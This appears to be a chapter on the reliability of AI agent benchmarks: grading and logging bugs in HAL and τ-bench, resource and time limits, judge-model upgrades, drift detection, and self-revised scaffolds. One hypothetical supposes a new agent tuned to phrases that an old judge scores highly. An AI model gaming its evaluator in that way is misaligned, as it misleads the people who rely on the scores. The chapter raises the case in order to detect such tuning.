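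This is good evidence that many strict tests had rejected working patches, but it doesn't show that all 61% were correct. The loosened version of one pylint test would accept a file path that the issue gives no reason to accept. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two models that had flagged the tasks, so its verdict was partly a repeat of its earlier one.

If every patch that passed a loosened test were correct, the median leading submission would gain 45 tasks. That gain would raise an agent that passes 390 of the 500 tasks from 78% to 87%. But Dong, Zhan and Hu report that the stricter tests from Yu and colleagues reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, this agent would lose about 69 tasks. Applying both corrections gives 366 tasks, or 73%. This calculation is rough because both corrections depend on altered tests that may be wrong, but it shows that the false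 failures in OpenAI's audit don't imply that scores on Verified are too low overall.

### Whether corrected tests change the ranking

With the loosened tests, 28 of the 30 leading submissions would change rank. *UTBoost* changed 11 of 45 ranks on Verified. Rank changes mean little when agents are practically tied. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) notes that the top two entries each solved 396 tasks and six more were within 14 tasks of them. None of the 29 pairs it compared among the leading entries differed by more than chance could explain.

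Dong, Zhan and Hu tested whether correcting the tests improves the ranking of agents. They rescored the top 30 agents with the stricter tests, and 8 of the 18 adjacent pairs that had not been tied swapped places. Removing the same share of passes at random also reversed about 8 pairs (95% range 4 to 11). Adjacent agents typically differ by only one or two tasks, so almost any change of this size will reorder some of them.

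The correction was still useful for coarser comparisons. With the original tests, the leader and the agents statistically indistinguishable from it made up 23 of the 30 agents. The stricter tests reduced that group to five.

A larger error can change which system ranks first. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined 4,320 runs in which a faulty grader had read the state of the reference solution. Correcting the fault lowered the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%, with drops of 24.0 to 33.6 points depending on the agent. Before the correction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ranked first at 98.0%, practically tied with Qwen3.7-Plus. Afterward, Qwen3.7-Plus led with 73.1%.

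## Grading and logging errors in two agent leaderboards

Even when the tasks and tests are sound, errors can occur in the software that detects when the agent has finished, starts the grader, adds up the cost and stores the record. The software can make these errors without crashing. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports four such errors in two public leaderboards, found using only published files and without running an agent.

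One of the two is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). Its builders wanted to replace each team's own evaluation code, which was slow and full of bugs, and to report agents' cost as well as their accuracy. HAL's shared harness can run any agent with a minimal interface, and it logs every model call. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) used it for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. They published the logs and searched some of them for problems. They found that one scaffold's prompt contained examples taken from the test tasks, and they withdrew its results.

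On each of three benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues also compared a scaffold written for that benchmark with HAL's Generalist scaffold, which has the same general-purpose tools on every benchmark. They concluded that using a general scaffold substantially reduces accuracy.

### Conversations that were never graded

One of those three benchmarks was the airline part of τ-bench, where HAL compared the Generalist with a scaffold called Tool-Calling. The gaps could be large. For example, HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page listed o4-mini, on its high reasoning setting, at 56% with Tool-Calling and 18% with the Generalist.

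The grader in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) runs when a conversation ends, either because the simulated customer replies with a special stop message or because the agent transfers the customer to a human. It compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would produce, and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts.

The Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. This message is unexpected, so the simulated customer usually replies with something other than the stop message. Because the agent has already exited, the conversation then never formally ends and the grader never starts. HAL stored a score of zero for these runs, as it would for a failure.

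The same thing could happen in the shop. The assistant refunds the kettle correctly, writes "Your refund is on its way" and exits. The customer replies "Thanks, how long will it take?" The database contains the right refund, but the harness never checks it.

HAL's harness graded 98% of the Tool-Calling scaffold's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's. Liu scored the ungraded conversations by replaying the agent's actions on a fresh copy of the database and applying the benchmark's own grading rule. The analysis covers the 41 of 50 tasks whose correct solution reads or changes the database. On these tasks, re-grading raised the Generalist's accuracy across all its runs from 0.30 to 0.43. Across the nine models that HAL had run with both scaffolds, the Generalist had trailed Tool-Calling by 13 points, but the two tied after re-grading.

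| Model | Tool-Calling, re-graded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, re-graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

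Tool-Calling still leads for seven of the nine models, down from eight, but for five of those seven its lead is now three points or less. The two scaffolds tie overall because the Generalist is ten or eleven points ahead with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each figure comes from only one or two runs of about 41 tasks, which is too few to show which scaffold is better for a particular model.

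Liu also tested the replay method on conversations that HAL had graded. It reproduced the recorded score for 97% of Tool-Calling's conversations and 84% of the Generalist's. Almost all of the Generalist's mismatches were conversations that HAL had passed and the replay failed, so the corrected scores may still be slightly too low.

### What the corrected scores support

Most of the Generalist's gain comes from tasks where the agent should look something up but change nothing. The grader generally passes an agent on these tasks if the database is unchanged, as the do-nothing agent's results showed, so an agent that read the booking, misunderstood the policy and gave up could pass too.

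Judging by the published accuracies, re-grading turned roughly 80 failures into passes. Only 23 of these were on tasks that require a change to the database, where the Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23, the agent had made the required change, which an idle agent could not have done. Even then, a correct database doesn't guarantee success, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because the agent may have skipped a confirmation that the policy requires.

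The re-grading makes the comparison between the scaffolds fairer, since the same lenient rule had already applied to nearly all of Tool-Calling's conversations. It is much weaker evidence that the Generalist can do 43% of the tasks. Some of the benchmark's answer keys are also wrong. HAL's cleaned subset, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, leaves out tasks whose answer keys contradict the policy, for instance by cancelling flights that the policy says the agent must not cancel.

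The tie also doesn't show that a general scaffold performs as well as a specialised one. The two scaffolds had different step limits, and Tool-Calling had the airline's policy in its prompt while the Generalist had to open a file to read it. On the other two benchmarks, the specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. The missing grades come from τ-bench's rule for ending a conversation, so they are no reason to doubt the results on those two benchmarks.

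### Costs counted twice

HAL plots each agent's accuracy against its cost, so users can see whether a more accurate agent is worth the extra money. Many of the plotted costs were double the real amount.

A scaffold often calls a model through a wrapper, a library that lets the same code work with models from different companies. The wrapper then calls the company's own software. HAL's logging tool recorded both calls, one nested inside the other, with the same reply and token count. The cost calculation added up every record, so it counted the cost of these replies twice.

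The nesting depended on the scaffold and the model provider. Of the 134 runs Liu checked, the reported cost was exactly double the correct cost in 70 and correct in 46. Across all runs with usable data, reported costs were 36.5% too high. The leaderboard listed one run of Claude Opus 4.1 on the airline tasks at $149.98, but the real cost was $74.99. Either cost is plausible for fifty tasks, so a reader had no reason to suspect an error.

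HAL's cost errors could distort comparisons between agents because they affected only some runs. If HAL had doubled every cost, the comparisons would still have been right. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, all ten runs of one scaffold had correct costs, while most runs of the other two were recorded at about twice the correct cost. To see the effect, suppose agent A solves 50% of the tasks for $20 and agent B solves 45% for $30, so A is both better and cheaper. If the harness doubles only A's cost, to $40, B wrongly appears cheaper.

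The largest cost differences would remain after a correction. Kapoor and colleagues reported that one web agent cost nine times as much as another whose accuracy was within two percentage points. Even if HAL had doubled the recorded cost of only the more expensive agent, that agent would still have cost more than four times as much as the other.

HAL's researchers already knew about the duplicate records and had removed them when preparing transcripts for a separate analysis, but the cost calculation still included them.

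### The grader's actions in the agent's record

τ-bench's grader determines what the final database should contain by resetting the database and carrying out the correct actions. The software records every action it executes in a single list, which therefore includes both the agent's actions and the grader's. HAL stored the whole list as the agent's actions.

Liu compared these lists with the raw logs of what each model had written and found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, a complete, correct solution appears even though the agent used no tools. A researcher who counted the agent's steps or trained a new model on these records would unknowingly include the grader's actions.

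The extra actions also make the records inconsistent with their own scores. Among records with at least two reference actions (not counting any that end the conversation), replaying the stored list reproduced the recorded score only 70% of the time. Removing the grader's actions raised this to 92%.

Cutting off the end of each list does not always remove the grader's actions. When the Generalist transferred a customer to a human colleague, the grader ran immediately, and the harness then added the Generalist's closing message, which left the grader's actions in the middle of the list. In the first report, in September 2026, Liu counted a conversation as graded only if the reference actions came last, and so missed 73 graded conversations. Liu posted a correction in November.

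### Re-grading old runs with new code

When maintainers fix a benchmark's grading code, they can re-grade saved conversations instead of paying to run every agent again. τ²-bench, the second leaderboard in the audit, has a command for this. Liu tried it with four versions of the code on public files from three parts of the benchmark.

The maintainers had announced the change to the banking tasks and warned that old and new scores were not comparable. Because the change fixed overly strict grading, no pass became a failure in Liu's re-grade, as expected. It still reversed the order of 4 of the 136 pairs among the leaderboard's 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

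On the airline tasks, a new release changed the grading criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks. The maintainers listed the changes but did not warn that they affected comparisons. Re-grading four older files changed 77 of 800 verdicts, some in each direction. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. Anyone who compared a re-graded file with one graded under the old criteria could mistake the effect of the new criteria for a difference between the models.

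The telecom re-grade was wrong. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the simulated customers in these tasks have their own tools, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off on a simulated phone. The benchmark also has a solo mode with no customer, where the agent controls the customer's tools as well as its own.

The re-grading command rebuilds the environment according to whether a file came from solo mode, which it checks by looking for one particular agent name. Four files came from a closely related solo agent with a different name, so the command built their environments without the phone's tools. If the agent had fixed a phone by switching off airplane mode, the replayed action failed because the tool did not exist. The command printed a warning, carried on with the phone still in airplane mode and scored the task as a failure.

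The four files' scores fell by 59 to 82 points, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17, and the command finished without an error. Another file, from the solo agent whose name the command recognises, kept its original score, which suggests that the name check caused the drops. Without the old score for comparison, a reader could easily conclude that the agent is bad at telecom tasks.

### The maintainers' response

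Liu reported the three HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7 a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three. By then HAL had added notes to the leaderboard warning that costs are overstated by different amounts in different rows, and that the Generalist's airline scores are lower bounds that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. The notes also tell users to remove the reference actions from the records.

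As of November 3, HAL had not recalculated the costs or changed the published records. Its team had stopped adding new models and had archived the code in July. People who downloaded the records or copied a score before October may never see the notes.

Liu also reported the underlying fault in τ-bench and the re-grading problems in τ²-bench. The maintainers had not replied to either report by November 3, and a volunteer's fix for the solo-mode check was still waiting for approval.

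Liu expects similar errors on other leaderboards, because they combine logging tools, scaffolds and graders in much the same way. That is plausible, but an audit of two leaderboards can't show how common the errors are. Publishing the share of runs that the harness actually graded, as Liu recommends, would be a simple check.

### Computing resources and time limits

A score can also depend on the computer that runs the agent, even if the grading and logging are correct. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes an experiment on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

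Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system treated this amount as both a guarantee and a strict limit, so it stopped any run that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly. Infrastructure errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail, and Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, whose system tolerates brief overruns.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from a strict limit at the recommended amount to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict limit to 2.1% with three times the resources and 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than under the strict limit (p < 0.01).

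Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount mainly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. Some approaches work only with plenty of memory. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some agents start by installing several large software packages. Under the strict limit, they run out of memory before writing any code, while an agent that does the mathematics with Python's standard library can still succeed.

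The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. With 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two amounts of computing resources for each task, a guaranteed allocation and a higher limit at which the system stops the run. The gap should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that scores at the two amounts differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount, because tripling the amount did not significantly raise the score (p = 0.40).

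This test is weak because a team that runs few trials will find almost any difference within the noise. Anthropic's figures imply that tripling the resources raised the score by about 2 points. With p = 0.40, the 95% interval runs from roughly −3 to +6 points, so the higher resource limit may make the benchmark noticeably easier. It would be safer to decide in advance how large a difference is acceptable, and then run enough trials to rule out a larger one.

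Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the agents ran with the same documented resources. Scores still vary by chance when the resources match. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the run.

Time limits can matter even more. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) removed the limits on both memory and time, and scores on Terminal-Bench 2 rose by roughly 5% to 10% across models. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a repaired version of the benchmark and changed only the time limit. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with the Terminus-2 scaffold. With a limit 32 times as long,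 most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed. Unlike the Generalist's missing grades, this is a real difference between the scaffolds. It would matter if customers were waiting for an answer, but a team that runs its agents overnight could reasonably ignore it.

According to Terminal-Bench (2026), eight of the 89 tasks had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably, and the maintainers fixed these in version 2.1. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench adopted Anthropic's method of setting resources and gave agents eight hours for every task, a limit that the leading models rarely or never reach. Terminal-Bench now changes the first part of its version number when users need to run the agents again, for example after a change in resources, and the second part when re-grading the saved runs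 is enough.

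## Separating a better agent from a changed judge

A team that saves its agents' outputs can re-grade them to find out how much of a higher score comes from the agent and how much from a new judge. Suppose the shop's harness reported a pass rate of 62% for the old version of the assistant and now reports 75% for the new one, but the builders switched to a newer judge in between. They can have both judges score both sets of outputs:

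| | Old judge | New judge | Difference between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 62% | 70% | 8 points |
| New agent | 66% | 75% | 9 points |
| Difference between agents | 4 points | 5 points | |

Each column compares the two agents under one judge, and each row compares the two judges on the same outputs. The new agent accounts for 4 or 5 points of the 13-point rise, and the new judge accounts for the other 8 or 9.

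The split isn't exact because the new judge raises the new agent's score by one point more than the old agent's, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Averaging over both orders of making the changes, as the Shapley value does, attributes 4.5 points to the agent and 8.5 to the judge. The builders could also report just the agent's gain of 5 points, measured with the judge they now use.

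The grid requires no new agent runs, but the builders must have saved everything the judge needs, including the final state of the database. They should also compare only tasks that both versions attempted. If the old judge is no longer available, they can still re-grade the old outputs with the new judge and compare 70% with 75%.

A changed rubric adds a third factor. Two agents, two judges and two rubrics give eight scores, all from the same two sets of outputs. The builders may have reworded the rubric when they changed judges, in which case the "new judge" column reflects both changes. If the newer judge model passes 64% of the old outputs with the old wording and 70% with the new wording, then about 2 points of the 8-point rise come from the judge model and 6 from the rubric.

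The builders can't learn from the grid which judge is right. People might pass 55% of the old outputs, or 80%, and the builders would need human labels to find out. Even the 4 or 5 points may be wrong, since a judge's error rates can differ between agent versions.

The grid also cannot reliably detect an agent tuned to one of the judges. If the new agent had learned phrases that the old judge scores highly, it might gain 12 points under the old judge and 1 under the new one. A real improvement that the new judge fails to detect could produce the same result. If both judges score the phrases highly, the gain will look real under both. Telling a real improvement from tuning requires blind human grading of outputs from both versions of the agent.

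### Replacing the judge

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. They followed two upgrade paths: Qwen3 models of increasing size, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. On three datasets the judge chose the better of two answers, and on the fourth, Judge's Verdict, it gave each answer one of three grades. Two models from other families served as reference judges. The table shows how often the judges matched the reference labels.

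| Dataset | Items | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (deliberately misleading pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The researchers tested every step along both paths on the three datasets of pairs. After correction for the number of tests, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a significant gain, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar it raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%, but the smallest judge had done no better than chance. No MiniMax upgrade changed accuracy significantly on these datasets, and the largest change was 2.2 points.

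Two judges that each choose correctly on 80% of pairs can still disagree on as many as 40% of them. A new release of the judge model could therefore change which agent looks better without being more or less accurate overall.

### Position and verbosity bias

An upgrade can also change a judge's biases. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears (often first), and verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers even when they are no better.

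Yang and colleagues measured position bias on LLMBar by swapping the two answers. This changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts, but only 11.7% to 14.7% of those from the four MiniMax judges. The newest MiniMax judge, M2.7, had the highest rate of the four. When a verdict changes after a swap, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so at least 7% of M2.7's verdicts were wrong. They also measured verbosity bias by padding answers with a fixed, harmless text. The score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

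Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, with a correlation of −0.96. This is partly automatic, since a judge that is nearly always right can't change its verdict often. The correlation doesn't justify skipping the swap check when a team switches to a better judge.

Showing the answers in random order stops position bias from favouring one agent, but it doesn't correct for bias towards longer answers. If the new agent writes longer replies and the new judge gives more credit for length than the old one did, the agent's gain will look larger in the new judge's column. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that verbosity bias varies between model families, so a correction tuned for one provider's judge may not work for another's.

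### Why repeated votes add little

Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can improve its accuracy if its errors are independent. With three votes, a judge that is right 80% of the time would then be right 89.6% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2).

But a judge that gets an item wrong once will probably get it wrong again. To allow for this, Yang and colleagues gave each item its own probability q that the judge is right, which follows a beta distribution:

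q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

Here p is the judge's overall accuracy and ρ is the correlation between its errors on repeated votes. When ρ is close to 1, the judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on the rest. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, three votes raise accuracy from 80% to only about 80.5%.

On LLMBar, ρ was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen judges. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. The formula predicted the accuracy of such juries to within two points, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points. Mixing different models also helped less than independence would predict.

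Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate for up to three rounds, which produced much larger changes. Debates between Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 raised accuracy by 24.3 points between the first and final rounds, to 89.7%. But GLM-5.1 alone had scored 90.0%, so the debate may mostly have let the stronger judge win. The program also recorded an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A and did not log how often this happened, so some of the gain could have come from replies that became readable in later rounds.

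### Three ways a new version can differ

Average scores can hide a large change in a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They then looked at which proposals ranked in the top 30%, as a team might when choosing what to fund.

| Upgrade | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% replaced | Excess over repeating one version |
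|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (not significant) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The changes in average score are in standard deviations (SD). The last column is needed because running the same judge twice also changes the selection. Most of the turnover for Qwen and Mistral would have happened without an upgrade, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the new version.

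Qwen's shift was the simplest, since the new version was more lenient towards weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Gemma's average score hardly changed, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on weak proposals and 0.43 SD more lenient on strong ones. Adding a constant to the old scores can't reproduce both changes. No formula based only on the old score can fully correct for such a shift, because two proposals that both got a 6 from the old judge may get a 4 and an 8 from the new one. Even for Qwen, the best straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores changed.

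The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different, specific justification for each, so a person reading a few might not have noticed the problem. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores. The same judge could still tell good from bad in code reviews, so a test on one kind of work may not reveal a failure on another.

Zhang and Yang tested whether the new versions were better judges by having them score proposals known to be sound or flawed. The gap between the two groups' scores grew from 1.88 to 3.17 SD for Qwen and from 1.00 to 3.92 SD for Gemma, but shrank from 0.73 to 0.24 SD for Mistral. The Qwen and Gemma upgrades therefore seem to have improved the judge while making its scores incomparable with the old ones.

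Zhang and Yang propose a test of about 200 judge calls before switching to a new judge. The team should reject the new judge if its scores cluster at one value or no longer separate good work from bad. If the ranking has changed by more than repeated runs of one version would explain, the team should re-grade the old outputs or keep the old judge. If only the average has moved, the team can convert the scores. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but then applied them unchanged to two further upgrades. In the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the test correctly detected that the new judge was stricter but underestimated the effect. The two versions put 12.5% of the test proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off, compared with 33% of the full set.

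### When the judge changes without notice

A provider may update a judge without telling its users. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to detect this while a product is running. The product's team sets aside some outputs with human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. The anchors never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels must come from the judge or its prompt.

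Checking this gap with an ordinary significance test after every new score often causes a false alarm. Each test has a 5% chance of one, so at least one is likely over hundreds of tests. In Li's simulations, false alarms occurred in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li instead used a method that works like betting. It starts with a stake of 1 and, at each new anchor score, bets that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, the chance that it ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however often the team checks.

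With 200 anchors, one of which was re-scored for every five incoming items, the method detected a real switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. Another test kept the same judge model but told it to reserve the top mark for flawless work, which lowered the scores and made the product appear worse. Li's rule attributed the change to the judge if the alarm on the anchors came no more than 300 items after the main monitor's alarm. It correctly identified the judge change in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries.

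In half of those runs the product had also become worse. The rule still reports only a judge change, because a changed judge makes the alarm about the product unreliable. The team would have to re-grade saved outputs to find the real decline. Using too few anchors is also risky. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every twenty items, the method wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated judge changes on chatbot answers to the product.

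### Letting models revise their own scaffolds

When code scores the runs and the code doesn't change, a higher score can't come from a new judge. It may still come from chance, or from changes that help only on the tasks used during development. Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, studied this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of video-game-like puzzles whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. (The "harness" in their title is the scaffold.)

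The score rewards an agent for finishing levels in few actions. If b is a human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, the agent earns

min{100 × (b/a)², 115}

for a completed level, and nothing if it needs more than five times the baseline. An agent that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 earns 25 points. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed 100.

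Seven models took part, two of them at two levels of reasoning effort, making nine set-ups. Each set-up built three scaffolds independently, using the same coding tool. The model then played five development games through each scaffold, received the records and scores, and revised the code. It did this twice, with no human edits. The researchers also ran all three versions of each scaffold on 20 held-out games, whose results the models never saw.

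After two revisions, the mean score rose by 8.42 points on the development games but only 2.80 on the held-out ones. The 95% interval for the held-out gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped on average there. The 5.62-point gap between the gains has an interval of 1.78 to 9.77. The two sets of games started with similar scores, 26.13 and 24.54, so the development games were not simply easier. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because it falls to 3.02 points when one of the five development games is left out.

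Some scaffolds also got worse, which the averages don't show. Of the 27 final scaffolds, 15 scored higher than the original on the held-out games and 12 scored lower. The mean score rose on 13 games and fell on seven, with changes ranging from a gain of 20.44 points to a loss of 15.03. One model replaced a continuous record of its play with separate calls and short notes, among other changes. Its cost per game fell from $31.39 to $7.18, but its held-out score also fell, from 43.95 to 21.99.

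Some of these changes are noise. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one finished scaffold ten times on the same 20 games, its score ranged from 43.38 to 55.37, with a standard deviation of 3.99. They also re-ran the first and last versions of three scaffolds three times each. One scaffold still showed a large gain of 30.82 points (interval 9.97 to 51.67), and another still showed a large loss, at −16.57 points (−28.16 to −4.99). The third showed a small loss that was still indistinguishable from zero.

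### Choosing which revision to keep

The models were free to keep the previous version, but they changed at least 84 lines in every revision. Lehmann and Vahdati therefore tried using whichever of the three versions had scored highest on the development games. This rule kept the original scaffold in 9 of 27 cases. It raised the mean held-out gain to 4.53 points, with an interval of 0.81 to 8.68, and cut regressions from 12 to 5.

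This interval excludes zero, but the researchers devised the rule after seeing the held-out scores. The interval accounts for variation among the 27 scaffolds but not for the possibility that the researchers would have proposed another rule if this one had failed. Their records contain no sign of other rules, which is reassuring. Three of the scaffolds came later and could have served as a fresh test, but on those the rule gained only 0.08 points over always using the final version. A new experiment would have to set the rule in advance.

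A cautious team can still adopt the rule, because it takes few resources to apply and can leave the old version in place. But the team should measure the result on held-out tasks.

### Writing an update and benefiting from one

A scaffold can fail because a model built it badly or because the model can't use it well. Lehmann and Vahdati separated these causes with another grid, in which some models played through scaffolds that other models had built. GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, two weaker relatives of GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 1 to 6 points higher on average with Sol's scaffolds than with their own, so their play was holding them back. Claude Sonnet 5 was instead held back by the scaffolds it built. When Sol played through them, it scored only 1 to 2 points more than Sonnet had, but about 25 points less than with its own scaffolds.

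*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same distinction on a larger scale. Seven models wrote updates to an agent's instructions, stored skills or memory, and six models worked as the agent, on three benchmarks. Which model wrote the updates made little difference. The average gains from the best and worst writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any benchmark, and on one benchmark the small Qwen3.5-9B produced a larger gain than Claude Opus 4.6.

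The choice of agent mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-range Qwen3-235B gained up to 19.3 points from updates, while the weaker Qwen3-32B gained 4.4 and the stronger Opus 4.6 gained 2.6. Opus had less room to improve than Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-32B loaded the updated material only about 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models, and tended to stop following it during long tasks. These gains are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues took each agent's best result with three different writers.

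The poor scaffolds Sonnet wrote don't contradict the finding that it matters little which model writes the scaffold. Lin and colleagues' models edited parts of a working scaffold, while Lehmann and Vahdati's had to write a whole program, which gives a weak model more ways to fail.

Larger gains on unseen tasks are possible. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had models revise a scaffold using 160 visible tasks, then tested the final version on 448 others with the same underlying agent model. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the score from 29.7 to 46.3, close to the 47.5 of a human-designed scaffold. Most of the improvement came from search tasks, where the original scaffold had only a basic command-line tool.

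Huang and colleagues selected tasks that respond to better scaffolds, so a typical benchmark would probably show smaller gains. They selected the tasks using scaffolds written by four models, which may have favoured those models. Three of the four then took the top three places. As on ARC-AGI-3, later revisions sometimes did harm. Models often found a good design early and then made it worse.

### Telling a change from noise

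Even a complete grid can mislead if it rests on too few tasks. Suppose the shop's four scores come from 100 tasks. Under the old judge, the new agent passes 12 tasks that the old agent failed and fails 8 that it passed. The standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where b and c are the two counts and n is the number of tasks. This gives 4.5 points, so the agent's gain is 4 points with a 95% interval of about −5 to 13. If the new judge passes 10 of the old outputs that the old judge failed and fails 2 that it passed, its effect is 8 points with an interval of about 1 to 15. The builders can be fairly confident that the judge has changed, but not that the agent has improved.

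These intervals account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt, the judge and random variation between runs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains how to divide the variation in scores among such sources. Reliability is the share of that variation that comes from real differences between the models being tested.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses this approach to calculate how uncertain an average score is. With N items, V wordings of the prompt, M judges and R repeated runs, and leaving out terms for the temperature setting, the variance of the average is

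σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/NV + σ²(item × judge)/NM + σ²(wording × judge)/VM + σ²(residual)/NVMR

An "item × judge" term measures how much judges disagree about particular items after accounting for some judges being more lenient overall. Messing treats differences in overall leniency as a consequence of which judge a team chooses, not as random error, so the team has to report them separately.

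Ordinary intervals are too narrow because they omit the formula's wording term, which depends only on V and so does not shrink as N grows. Suppose the true pass rate is 70% and different wordings of the judge's prompt shift it with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one wording and 100 items, the ordinary margin is 9.0 points and the correct one is 10.7. With 10,000 items, the ordinary margin falls to 0.9 points but the correct one is still 5.9. The ordinary 95% interval would therefore contain the true rate about 90% of the time with 100 items and only 23% of the time with 10,000.

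Comparing two agents with the same judge and wording removes part of this problem, because anything that shifts both scores equally cancels out. Effects that differ between the agents remain, such as when the wording suits one agent's style better than the other's.

To measure the sources of variation, Messing had three judges decide whether 141 chatbot replies were safe, using five wordings, three temperatures and eight repetitions. This took 50,760 calls and cost about $12. The interaction between reply and judge made up 43.9% of the variance, while wording and temperature contributed less than 5% each. The judges largely agreed on how many replies were safe but disagreed about which ones. Using a single judge would have increased the variance of the average by 106%, and doubling the number of replies would have cut it by 38.7%.

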